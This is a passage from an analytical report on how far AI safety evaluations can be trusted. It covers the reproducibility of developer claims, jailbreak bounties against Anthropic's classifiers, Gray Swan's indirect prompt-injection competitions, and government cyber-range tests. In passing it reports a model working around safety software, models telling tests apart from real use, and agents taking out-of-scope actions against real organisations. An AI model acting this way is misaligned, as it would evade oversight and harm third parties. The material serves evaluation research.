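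The collection includes 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark for which both the developer and an outsider had reported results. On average, the developers' entries contained 0.0% of the basic details needed to repeat the test, and the outsiders' entries contained 16.6%. This suggests that developers document their tests worse, but 180 is a small part of the 49,865 pairs in the collection, and the outsiders' 16.6% is also poor. Some of the gap may come from how the results were collected. The software can import results directly from common testing tools, along with the settings they recorded. A setting mentioned in a footnote of a long system card might never reach the database, though a reader would also have to find that footnote.

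Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs, and that party seems usually to be an outsider rather than the developer. Developer-only reporting was most common on benchmarks for agents (15.1%) and general ability (12.5%), and it was rare on safety benchmarks (0.8%). So for public safety benchmarks, readers rarely have to rely on the developer's word alone.

This reassurance doesn't extend to tests that developers keep private. For example, one of the hacking tests in Anthropic's cards is internal, so outsiders cannot run it and publish a competing result. A single outside result can also be wrong. Reuel and colleagues found differences of more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups of results where several organisations had reported the same measure. They did not allow for random variation between runs, so some of these differences may be noise, but others could come from undocumented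 differences in set-up.

### Should safety claims have to be reproducible?

In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) call on NeurIPS, a major AI research conference, to require better documentation. They argue that in most machine learning research, more important results require more disclosure, but in AI safety they often require less. To check a developer's claim that its model refuses 94% of harmful prompts, outsiders need the prompts, the model version, the judging procedure and the scoring rules. Developers typically withhold the prompts and the instructions given to the people who rate the answers.

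The paper also cites the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gave developers an average score of 40 out of 100 for openness. According to the index, no major developer adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. This disclosure matters because a model may do well on questions it has seen before even if it can't handle new ones.

Vishwarupe and colleagues' main example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026. They chose it because it was the most open release they could find. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute, published their own evaluations. But Anthropic withheld key parts of the risk assessment and relied substantially on its own methods to measure the model's capabilities, so outsiders still could not reproduce the safety claims.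 Outsiders are unlikely to be able to reproduce such claims for less open releases.

Developers can reply that some of these details are dangerous or confidential. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept this and propose three levels of disclosure:

- **Public:** authors release everything needed to rerun the test. This is the default.
- **Controlled:** if release would be risky, authors show the material to a confidential panel or approved auditors, and publish a summary and their reasons for withholding the rest.
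- **Restricted:** if even confidential review is impossible, authors may still describe the result, but they may not use it to claim that a model is below a danger threshold or that its safeguards are adequate.

Authors would list every safety claim in their paper, the material needed to check each one, and the level of disclosure they want. Reviewers could reject the level they request, so authors could not withhold everything just by declaring it too dangerous to share.

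This is a good answer to the objection about dangerous details, because it separates who may see the evidence from whether anyone has checked it. It also discourages secrecy, since a developer that keeps its test to itself has to make a weaker claim.

The proposal would affect system cards less than research papers. Anthropic publishes its cards on its own website and doesn't need a conference's approval. Vishwarupe and colleagues expect some indirect influence, since cards cite conference research and regulators use that research when they write standards. But a company under commercial pressure could respond by putting its strongest safety claims only in its cards, where the rule would not apply.

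General reporting standards could also influence system cards. The list of claims in the NeurIPS proposal draws on STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting AI evaluations. Reuel and colleagues say STREAM, like other earlier efforts, covers only part of what readers need. They also point out that few organisations have adopted standards that require new forms and checklists, because filling them in repeats work already done for a system card. Their software avoids this repetition by collecting details that are already public. It can show that a setting is missing, but the company still has to supply it.

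### Missing human baselines

Even a reproducible score can be hard to interpret if nobody knows how well people do on the same test. This particularly affects Anthropic's thresholds, because the company defines them in terms of people. A model crosses the lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It crosses the higher one if it could do the work of the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

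Evaluators could test the lower threshold by giving a harmless but similar task to two groups of novices, only one of which has the model, and comparing the results. For the higher threshold, they could give experts and the model the same problems. Both kinds of study cost far more than rerunning an automated test, and people with the right expertise are scarce. Reuel and colleagues nevertheless list baselines among the things evaluators should settle before testing.

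The summary of the Opus 5.5 card gives no human scores for weapons or AI research and mostly compares the model with other Claude models. It says that Opus 5.5 differs only modestly from Mythos 5.1 on weapons and shares several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold. If Anthropic misjudged how Mythos 5.1 compares with human experts, it will probably repeat the mistake with Opus 5.5. The Fable and Mythos 5.1 card compares the model with Anthropic's own researchers, but one of the main comparisons is a discussion of the model's "qualitative shortcomings". That discussion may well be accurate, since the researchers work with the model every day, but an outsider cannot tell from it how far the model is behind them or how quickly it is catching up.

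### What self-run tests can establish

Developers' own tests are good at finding specific failures. If Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 has become worse at handling conversations about surveillance, a company that uses the model can add protections for them. It can do this without knowing how common such conversations are.

Developers can also measure how a model has changed if they keep the test the same. Mowshowitz reports that Opus 5 responded appropriately in 69% of longer test conversations about self-harm, compared with 58% for Fable 5 and 54% for Mythos 5. If Anthropic gave each model the same conversations, used enough of them and scored them by the same rules, these results are decent evidence of improvement, even if the test is unrealistic. The same condition applies to the record audit score for Opus 5.5. Anthropic says it recently added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios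 based on real incidents to its alignment testing. If these additions affected the audit score, comparing it with older models' scores is fair only if Anthropic also ran those models on the new material.

Testing how often a model follows its developer's guidelines can show a clear trend, but it cannot show that the guidelines are right, so people can still disagree about whether the change is good. Opus 5 followed Anthropic's guidelines on eating disorders less often than earlier models did. Mowshowitz considers this an improvement because he thinks the answer that follows the guidelines is often not the best one for the user.

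Comparisons between companies are much weaker. Anthropic generally takes its figures for other developers' models from their own publications or public leaderboards, so differences in test set-up may explain part of any gap. Mowshowitz would like every developer to run the others' tests, which would help customers choose between models and make it harder for a company to publish only the tests on which its model does well.

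If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, running more tests of the same kind will measure its behaviour in tests more precisely without showing how it behaves in real use. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model could often distinguish tests from real use, even when it did not mention this in its output. He agreed with the company that this was not yet distorting the results much. Developers can partly get around the problem by monitoring real use, which is how Anthropic discovered that Mythos 5.1 was working around safety software.

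## Prize challenges and red-teaming competitions

A developer's staff can only try the attacks they think of, so some developers also pay outsiders to attack their models. Some offer a bounty, a reward for anyone who reports a particular kind of failure. HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with security researchers, runs bounties for Anthropic. Developers can also use competitions in which hundreds of people attack many companies' models at once. Gray Swan, a start-up, hosts these on an online platform called the Arena.

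These events produce impressive numbers that are easy to misread. Even the results for one product can seem to contradict each other.

### Three tests of one safeguard

Constitutional Classifiers are filters that check what a user sends and what the model writes back. Anthropic developed them to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To train them, the company drew up a list of allowed content, such as recipes for mustard, and forbidden content, such as recipes for mustard gas, and used Claude to generate many examples of each. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports three tests of the filters.

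Anthropic started with a private bounty, inviting outsiders to attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a prototype of the filters switched on. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. The top reward of $15,000 required a universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that got detailed answers to all ten, and nobody found one.

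The prototype refused too many harmless questions, though, and used a lot of computing power. A filter that blocked everything would pass any test of this kind but be useless as a product. Anthropic therefore built a more practical version and tested it with 10,000 computer-generated attack prompts. The share that succeeded was 86% without the filters and 4.4% with them.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week attacking a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Entrants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of effort. Four entrants got answers to all eight questions. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that one of them used a universal jailbreak, one used a borderline universal jailbreak,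 and the other two used several different jailbreaks. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

| | Private bounty | Generated prompts | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | Prototype | Updated version | Demonstration version |
| Exposure | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | 10,000 prompts | 339 people, about 3,700 hours |
| Success means | One technique answers all ten questions | One prompt gets through | All eight questions answered; "universal" if one technique does it |
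| Result | None | 4.4%, against 86% without filters | Four entrants passed, one with a universal jailbreak |

About 440 of the generated prompts got past the updated filters. A prompt that gets one answer is a much smaller failure than a universal jailbreak, which works on every question, and a system can let hundreds of such prompts through and still have no known universal jailbreak.

The result also depends on how much detail makes an answer harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the research paper on the filters of the same name, includes instructions for an automated judge to compare each answer with a list of expected topics. To count as a success, an attack has to produce an answer that covers a minimum number of them. With a higher minimum, fewer attacks would have succeeded. Some jailbreaks also make the model's answers worse, so an attacker may get past the filters but receive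 poor instructions. In later work, Anthropic found that some techniques reduced Claude's score on a test of advanced science questions from 74% to as low as 32%.

Only the test with generated prompts had a baseline, so it is the best evidence that the filters have an effect. But the prompts were fixed, whereas a person would revise a prompt that failed. Anthropic had also trained the filters on generated text, some of it rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks. If the test prompts resembled the training examples, the 4.4% success rate probably underestimates how often new kinds of attack would succeed.

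The results of the two tests with human attackers may be more consistent than they seem. If attackers find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours of effort, as they did in the public test, they have about a 44% chance of finding none in 3,000 hours. The private bounty's clean result is therefore weak evidence that the prototype was stronger than the version that failed in February.

This comparison wrongly treats every hour of effort as equal. In the public challenge, an automated grader immediately told entrants whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic argues that this made the challenge easier than a real attack, because a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could watch for suspicious accounts and fix weaknesses as they appeared. Both points are reasonable, but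 real attackers don't have to stop after seven days.

The grader made some mistakes, refusing to mark about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on the fourth question. Anthropic estimates that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions, and it re-marked the work of two people who had passed seven levels but not the eighth. It also gives 339 as both the number of participants and the number of people who passed the first question, so the participant total may leave out people who tried but never passed a question.

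### Anthropic's bounties since 2025

After the public challenge, Anthropic returned to invited attackers, offering them up to $25,000 in May 2025 for a universal jailbreak of unreleased filters running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025). When the bounty closed, the company added a note to its announcement saying participants would move on to a new programme for Claude Opus 4. The note doesn't include the number of participants, the hours they spent or the result. Because outsiders know the test took place, they can infer something from the omission, although Anthropic may have reported the outcome elsewhere.

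Anthropic's bounty is now permanent. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats. Accepted participants get free access to a copy of the company's most advanced model with the same filters customers get. The program avoids two weaknesses of the earlier tests, the use of a prototype and a fixed closing date.

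Anthropic has also replaced the filters with a new version, Constitutional Classifiers++, which it described in January 2026. The new version adds about 1% to the computation required, compared with 23.7% for the earlier version that Anthropic tested on generated prompts. Anthropic reports that red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts.

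The company expresses this as 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand queries, or one per 198,000. This low rate is less reassuring than it looks because the attackers made nearly two attempts a minute, so many attempts must have been small variations on the one before. The result also equals one serious vulnerability per 1,700 hours, or about ten months of full-time work for one person. This less comforting figure is more useful for thinking about a determined attacker.

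The lack of a universal jailbreak also does not show that the new filters are better than the old ones. At the rate seen in the public challenge, 1,700 hours would pass without one about 63% of the time. Better evidence in Anthropic's account is that successful attempts by human attackers fell by more than half when the company started checking each answer together with its question.

The attackers also worked on more than one version of the system. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank HackerOne's red-teamers, the British and American government institutes, and the research organisation FAR.AI, who attacked "various versions". Outside attackers are useful during development because the developer can fix what they find, but hours spent attacking an earlier version don't count as testing of the final one.

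### Attacking many companies' models at once

A bounty run by one company cannot show whether its model is safer than a competitor's, because that comparison requires the same attackers to test both models.

Gray Swan ran a competition on indirect prompt injection in late 2025. In this kind of attack, somebody hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them. The user plays no part in the attack and may never notice it. The support agent from earlier sections would be an obvious target because it regularly reads messages from strangers.

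*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week competition in which 464 people competed for $40,000 by attacking 13 models from nine companies. The organisers wrote 41 scenarios but excluded four from the results because they had used them in a pilot round. Each scenario set up a conversation in which the agent was doing an ordinary job, such as sorting email or fixing code. It specified one place where the attacker could insert text and a harmful action for the agent to take.

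To succeed, an attacker usually had to make the agent carry out the action and keep its final reply from revealing it. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and an AI judge scored the reply from 0 to 10, with a pass mark of 7. The organisers based the pass mark on experience from earlier competitions and did not adjust it for this one.

Requiring concealment greatly lowered the measured attack success rate. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action about 16% of the time, but only about half of those cases also satisfied the AI judge, so its published attack success rate is 8.5%. A shop might care more about the 16%, because it loses money to a fraudster whether or not the agent mentions it afterwards.

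To make the competition fair, the organisers hid the models' names and gave each participant a different set of pseudonyms, so that nobody could target a particular company's model. The model shown by default was effectively random.

The competition's sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute and some of the developers. The paper's authors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, the UK institute and its American counterpart. Anthropic proposed the competition and commented on its design. Its Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust model, and the least robust was from Google, which has no employees among the authors.

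Meta helped to develop the scenarios and also had its own model in the competition. That looks awkward, but there is little sign that anyone tilted the results. The hidden names and automatic checks would have made that difficult, and Meta's entry was among the openly downloadable models, which generally did worse. Still, a developer who helps with the design may unintentionally favour the kinds of attack that its own model has already been trained to resist.

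Gray Swan has reasons both to please AI developers and to alarm their customers. *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, an article in Forbes' Bosnian edition, reports that its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan and a senior author of the paper, also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. But the company also sells software that protects businesses against prompt injection, so it benefits when people worry about the problem. These incentives may partly cancel out, but I would not assume they do.

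### Successes divided by what?

Entrants in the Gray Swan competition made 8,648 successful attacks. The organisers had to choose among several defensible denominators to convert this count into a rate.

Participants could try an attack, read the agent's reply and revise their approach as often as they liked. They asked for a judgement only when they thought they had succeeded. After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts, of which participants submitted 67,634 for judging. Attacks succeeded in 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of submissions. Counted by model, the success rate was 100%, because attackers broke each of the 13 models at least once.

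The paper's official rates are per attempt, not per submission. This is the more cautious choice for comparing models, because submissions leave out attempts that participants could see had failed. But it also makes the rates look low, since it counts every beginner's experiment and half-finished idea as an attack that the model resisted.

Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming Challenge, an earlier and larger event held in March and April 2025, shows the same spread. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios. About 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded, yet the paper gives an overall attack success rate of 12.7%. It calculates that rate per user session, not per attempt, which probably explains much of the gap. A summary of a talk by Zou, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, gives two more figures,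 a violation every 25 chats (4%) and "100% attack success rates".

| What is counted | 2025 challenge | Late 2025 competition |
|---|---|---|
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Successes per session or submission | 12.7% of sessions | 12.8% of submissions |
| Models broken at least once | 22 of 22 | 13 of 13 |

The near-identical columns don't show that agents were equally vulnerable in both, because the 2025 challenge also included direct attacks by the user, used different scenarios, and did not require entrants to conceal what the agent had done. Sessions and submissions are also different units.

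An attack success rate depends as much on what counts as a success as on what the successes are divided by. In another of its challenges, Gray Swan accepted an attack only if it worked in all of several test cases, and about 7% of submissions passed. The late 2025 competition required only one success, and when the organisers later repeated successful attacks on the same models, many failed.

A company can also describe its results using similar percentages with different denominators. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that its filters led Claude to refuse over 95% of the generated prompts, or all but 4.4%. In 2026, it wrote that the filters blocked 95% of the attacks that might otherwise have got past the model's training. The second figure compares the 4.4% of prompts that succeeded with the filters to the 86% that succeeded without them. The two figures agree only because the unprotected model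 let through so many prompts. If it had let through 10%, and the filtered system still let through 4.4%, Anthropic could have reported the same refusal rate of over 95%, but the filters would have stopped only 56% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

Attackers are more likely to succeed when they get several attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed 3.1% of the time against a single attempt and 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been about 38%. It is lower presumably because the model resists some attacks nearly every time and repeatedly fails against others. Claude Opus 5 failed 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, which is lower than Sol's failure rate against a single attempt.

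The right denominator for an attack success rate depends on how the rate will be used. Someone choosing between two models can compare successes per attempt, provided that the attackers were equally skilled, but someone defending a particular system needs to know in how many scenarios an attacker eventually succeeded. For Claude Opus 4.5, attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts and eventually succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%).

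### What the rankings can support

A competition is very good at proving that a weakness exists, because one successful attack is enough, however unusual the attacker. After the late 2025 competition, no developer of the 13 models could claim that its model was immune to prompt injection.

The large differences between models are also believable. Claude Opus 4.5 failed about 60 times in 12,000 attempts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro failed nearly 1,700 times in 19,600, a gap too large to be explained by luck. Dziemian and colleagues also report that most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, that models with more attackers did not have systematically higher failure rates, and that the models' ranking stayed much the same throughout the competition. These findings are good evidence against the idea that the differences arose simply because some models received more attention.

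Small differences in the results are less trustworthy because they depend heavily on what a few dozen people chose to try. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. The paper reports a 4.82% success rate in scenarios where agents used tools, with a 95% range of 4.68% to 4.96%. That range is too narrow because it treats repeated tries by the same person as independent.

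Test conditions also differed somewhat between models. The organisers switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other models kept it. Three models could not process images, so they skipped the scenarios in which an agent operates a computer through its screen. Gemini 2.5 Pro did especially badly in those scenarios, where attackers had a 16.2% success rate. Without them, it would still have ranked last, but by a much smaller margin.

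A follow-up test, in which the organisers tried 2,679 successful attacks on every model, produced a slightly different ranking. Claude Opus 4.5 was again the most robust, with 2.5% of the attacks succeeding. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 45%, now did better than models from Alibaba and Amazon, which failed more than half the time. More of the attacks had originally worked on models that were easier to break, including 344 on Gemini and only 44 on Opus. A buyer can reasonably conclude that Opus 4.5 was harder to attack than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not that the sixth-placed model was safer than the seventh.

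The 2025 challenge had a similar complication because OpenAI's o3 was added late, after participants had had weeks to improve their techniques on other models. According to the paper, this may have inflated o3's rate.

### Why the rates don't carry over to real use

A 0.5% attack success rate means that 0.5% of attacks succeed, so it can't be applied to every message an agent reads. Suppose a shop's support agent runs on Claude Opus 4.5 and reads 2,000 messages a day. The owner should not expect ten of them to hijack the agent, because nearly all come from customers asking about their deliveries. In a blog post for Gray Swan, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian (2026) comes close to suggesting otherwise. He points out that agents may process thousands of outside inputs daily and calls a 0.5% success rate at that scale a persistent risk.

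The paper warns against treating the rates as measures of security in real deployment and describes them as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to trigger, while a real attacker would have to guess. The organisers also asked for the developers' additional filters to be off, so the results describe the models alone, not the products customers buy.

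Even so, "upper bound" is too strong, because a criminal can experiment in private and then send only the attack that worked. When the organisers repeated successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally broken, at least half succeeded again. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on other models between 44% and 81% of the time. An attacker who has or buys one of these has a much better chance of success than 0.5%.

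The results also depend on who enters. Competitions attract people with spare time and an interest in breaking things. Forbes describes Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at a games company, who started because he found it funny to watch models fail. He took part in more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year and earned $10,000. Someone with an attack that could empty bank accounts might not disclose it for that amount.

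A single talented entrant can also change the results. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of attack that worked across several scenarios and models with only small changes. Four of the five each came from a single person, and the most successful family worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. If that one person had not entered, the models would have looked somewhat safer.

Entrants concentrate on whatever earns them money. In the 2025 challenge, Gray Swan paid prizes for the total number of successes, for speed and for being the first to break a model. The prize fund was $171,800, or less than $3 per success. Paying for quantity encourages people to find something that works and repeat it, which helps to collect a large set of attacks but inflates the number of successes. Anthropic instead pays thousands of dollars for a universal jailbreak and is not looking for narrow ones,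 so participants in its bounty have little reason to report a technique that works on only one question.

In August 2025, OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for previously unreported weaknesses in its gpt-oss models. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, welcomes the invitation to outsiders but asks who decides which risks are worth addressing. The challenge did not emphasise familiar problems such as misinformation or unhealthy attachments to chatbots, and she could not tell which weaknesses OpenAI already knew about or whether it had dealt with them. Rewarding novelty is a sensible way to fund the discovery of problems, but the number of winning entries does not show how common the known problems are.

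Sponsors also choose which harms to test. Anthropic's public challenge covered chemical weapons, and its current bounty covers biological ones. Good results on one do not necessarily extend to the other, let alone to fraud or hacking.

Finally, the length of an event can determine its reported result. In Anthropic's public challenge, nobody had passed all eight levels after five days, and all four successes came in the last two days. If Anthropic had planned a five-day event, it could have truthfully announced that its filters had survived. It also added cash prizes on the third day, which may have kept participants trying.

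In the Gray Swan competition, the number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign of levelling off. The success rate per attempt would therefore have been similar if the event had ended a week earlier or later. But the number of scenarios in which someone has broken a given model can only rise as an event goes on. Opus 4.5 faced fewer attempts than Gemini, so more attempts might have broken it in some of the 24 scenarios where nobody succeeded.

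### What participants may publish

Participants in Anthropic's current bounty must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under the rules, they may say that the programme exists and that they take part in it. Without permission, they may not reveal the test questions, details of the model and its safeguards, or any jailbreak they find, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Anthropic may use and publish everything they submit, and it alone decides whether a jailbreak reveals enough harmful information to earn a reward.

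Much of this secrecy is reasonable, since the questions concern biological weapons. But a ban on discussing weaknesses that no longer exist is harder to justify on safety grounds. If a participant thinks Anthropic has wrongly rejected a universal jailbreak, the public will probably never hear about it. The public has to trust the company's count of successes, as it does with a self-run test, even though outsiders made the attacks.

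Gray Swan has published the scenarios and judging software from its late 2025 competition, so anyone can test new attacks on any model. But it released only 95 of the successful attacks, all of which worked on one of Alibaba's models and on none of the closed models. Developers received the attacks on their own models and on models that anyone can download, while the British and American institutes received everything.

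This arrangement resembles the "controlled" level of disclosure in the NeurIPS proposal described earlier. The public cannot repeat the test in full, but two government bodies can. Dziemian explains that holding back part of the data also keeps the test useful, since a developer that had all the attacks could train its models to resist those specific ones. Developers can still train against the attacks on their own models, so an improvement in the next round may partly reflect old attacks that have stopped working. Gray Swan tries to limit this problem by writing new scenarios for each round.

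The institutes are not fully independent either. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI, the American institute, says that it contributed to the method of analysis. Its staff are well placed to check the results, but they would partly be checking their own work.

### The case for competitions

Despite these problems, competitions are often better than the usual alternative. Many security tests use a fixed set of attacks, which developers learn to block while attackers switch to new ones. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which adaptive attackers got past defences whose reported attack success rate had been 0%. CAISI similarly argues that real adversaries keep looking for new methods and tailor them to their target, and that competitions let evaluators observe people doing this.

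A test by the AI company Reflection shows how reassuring a fixed test can be. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes planting one standard malicious message in material that the company's model, Beam, would read. In one set of 560 trials, the attack succeeded 3.6% of the time. After Reflection added a short written policy telling Beam to ignore such instructions, the attack never succeeded. The company warns that this measures resistance to one fixed attack, not to people who adapt. Competitors in a red-teaming contest would quickly start looking for a way around the policy.

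The organisers also accept several of the criticisms. Dziemian and colleagues say that trying each attack only once may give unreliable results, and that repeating attacks would be better. They want different models to receive more equal attention, and more scenarios to be based on records of real work. In the scenarios built from real coding sessions, attackers succeeded 2.51% of the time, about half the rate for agents that used other tools. The artificial scenarios may therefore have exaggerated the danger, but the lower rate could also be because the models had more safety training on code.

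### How developers use the results

Developers now routinely use competitions to support their safety claims. In a press release, Gray Swan (2026) says that 11 recent system cards cite its work, including cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Reflection's report lists six rounds of the prompt injection competition between late 2025 and August 2026. In October, Gray Swan announced in its *Latest News* a redesigned platform and a $300,000 challenge, which it said had the largest prize pool yet.

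Regular rounds are useful because each one tests current models against current techniques, but they don't automatically show whether models are getting safer. A falling attack success rate could also mean that the new scenarios are harder or that the best attackers didn't take part. Organisers can rule out these explanations by keeping an old model in each round as a baseline.

Some developers report the results carefully. Reflection hired Gray Swan to attack Beam with Shade, an automated attacker trained partly on techniques from the competitions. Reflection gives both the success rate per attempt and a break rate, the share of scenarios in which any of up to 200 attempts worked. It reports that attempts rarely succeeded in any area, but that Shade could still succeed at least once in most scenarios on hacking, influence operations, general harmful content and prompt injection. A less candid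 company could have published only the success rate per attempt.

A competition can lend credibility before it has produced any evidence. In a section of the same report on "third party assurance", Reflection writes that Beam is included in a three-week public bounty that the company is co-sponsoring with other developers, but it gives no results. Paying for a public attack on its own model is a good sign about a company's attitude, but a buyer learns nothing about Beam's safety from the bounty until somebody publishes what the attackers found.

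## Tests by outside evaluators and how their results compare

People who enter prize competitions choose their own attacks. Government institutes and specialist non-profits work more systematically, giving several models the same tasks, often before the public can use the newest one. The developer doesn't score these tests, but it supplies the model and sometimes has a say in what the evaluator publishes.

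### What evaluators receive and may publish

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, says it studied more than 30 AI systems in two years. Developers let it test some models before release, and it can switch off the filters that stop customers from using a model for hacking.

Its American counterpart, CAISI, has similar arrangements. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with reduced safeguards or none, and its agreements allow for classified testing, so the public will probably never see some of the results. NIST also notes that the American government's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. One of these, by CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind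 the best models. That may well be right, but there is a selection effect in CAISI's published results, because it must publish evaluations of one country's models and may withhold those of another's.

The non-profit METR accepted limits on what it could publish when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). It received the final version, a "railfree" version (apparently one with fewer built-in restrictions) and the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says these teams checked only for confidential material and that METR changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal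 oversight. METR had earlier evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under the same terms.

Other outside testers also get access to versions that aren't public. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests on a launch candidate and a railfree version, with OpenAI's biology filters off. OpenAI (2025) also lists Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, as an outside partner.

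Outside evaluators also get different amounts of time. METR had 10 business days with Claude Opus 5.5. AISI and CAISI published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, one week after its release. They ran only some of their tests, which they attributed to how the model was hosted.

### Ten attempts on a simulated network

One of AISI's tests shows that even a good evaluator can sometimes learn little from a score. "The Last Ones" is a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. It has about 20 machines and a planned route of 32 steps, from first gaining access to controlling the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

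In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* found that a later snapshot (checkpoint) of the same model finished in 6 of 10. These two results don't establish that the model had become twice as good in a few weeks.

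Ten attempts are too few to support that. The table gives a 95% interval for each result, which is the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with it. The calculation assumes the attempts were independent.

| Model | Attempts finished | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
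| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

The intervals for the two Mythos checkpoints overlap between 26% and 65%. Intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference, so a direct comparison is useful. One checkpoint finished six of its ten attempts and the other finished three of ten. If they were equally good and luck decided which nine of the 20 attempts succeeded, a split at least this uneven would occur about 37% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 30% and 60%, AISI would need more than 40 attempts with each checkpoint. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, which probably explains why AISI made only ten with each.

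The newer checkpoint also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the first checkpoint had never finished it. So AISI is probably right that the model improved, and right to warn that a later version of the same model can change an estimate without a new release. The size of the improvement is much less certain.

Version changes also affect comparisons with older models. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI notes that its figures for earlier models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ slightly from the figures it published at launch.

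As in prize competitions, one success shows that a task is possible, but ranking models takes more evidence. CAISI (2026) reports that the best models finished in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, while Kimi K3 finished in 1, and concludes that Kimi K3 is significantly weaker. If two models were equally good, a gap as large as 1 versus 6 would arise by luck about 6% of the time, so the completed attempts alone are fairly weak evidence for that conclusion. The difference in average progress is more convincing, since Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test of 41 software weaknesses, the strongest models achieved the most serious kind of break-in on 20 on average, and Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

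The range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and running more attempts would not make it more realistic. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them. Failures also need careful interpretation. The first checkpoint never finished Cooling Tower, which is about industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so this failure is little evidence about its skill with industrial systems. The model was also still improving at the 100-million-token limit.

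### What happens when safeguards are off

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking challenge from July 2026, with 122 runs by seven models on two cyber ranges. AISI ran the models without safeguards and gave them internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test, aimed at real people and organisations.

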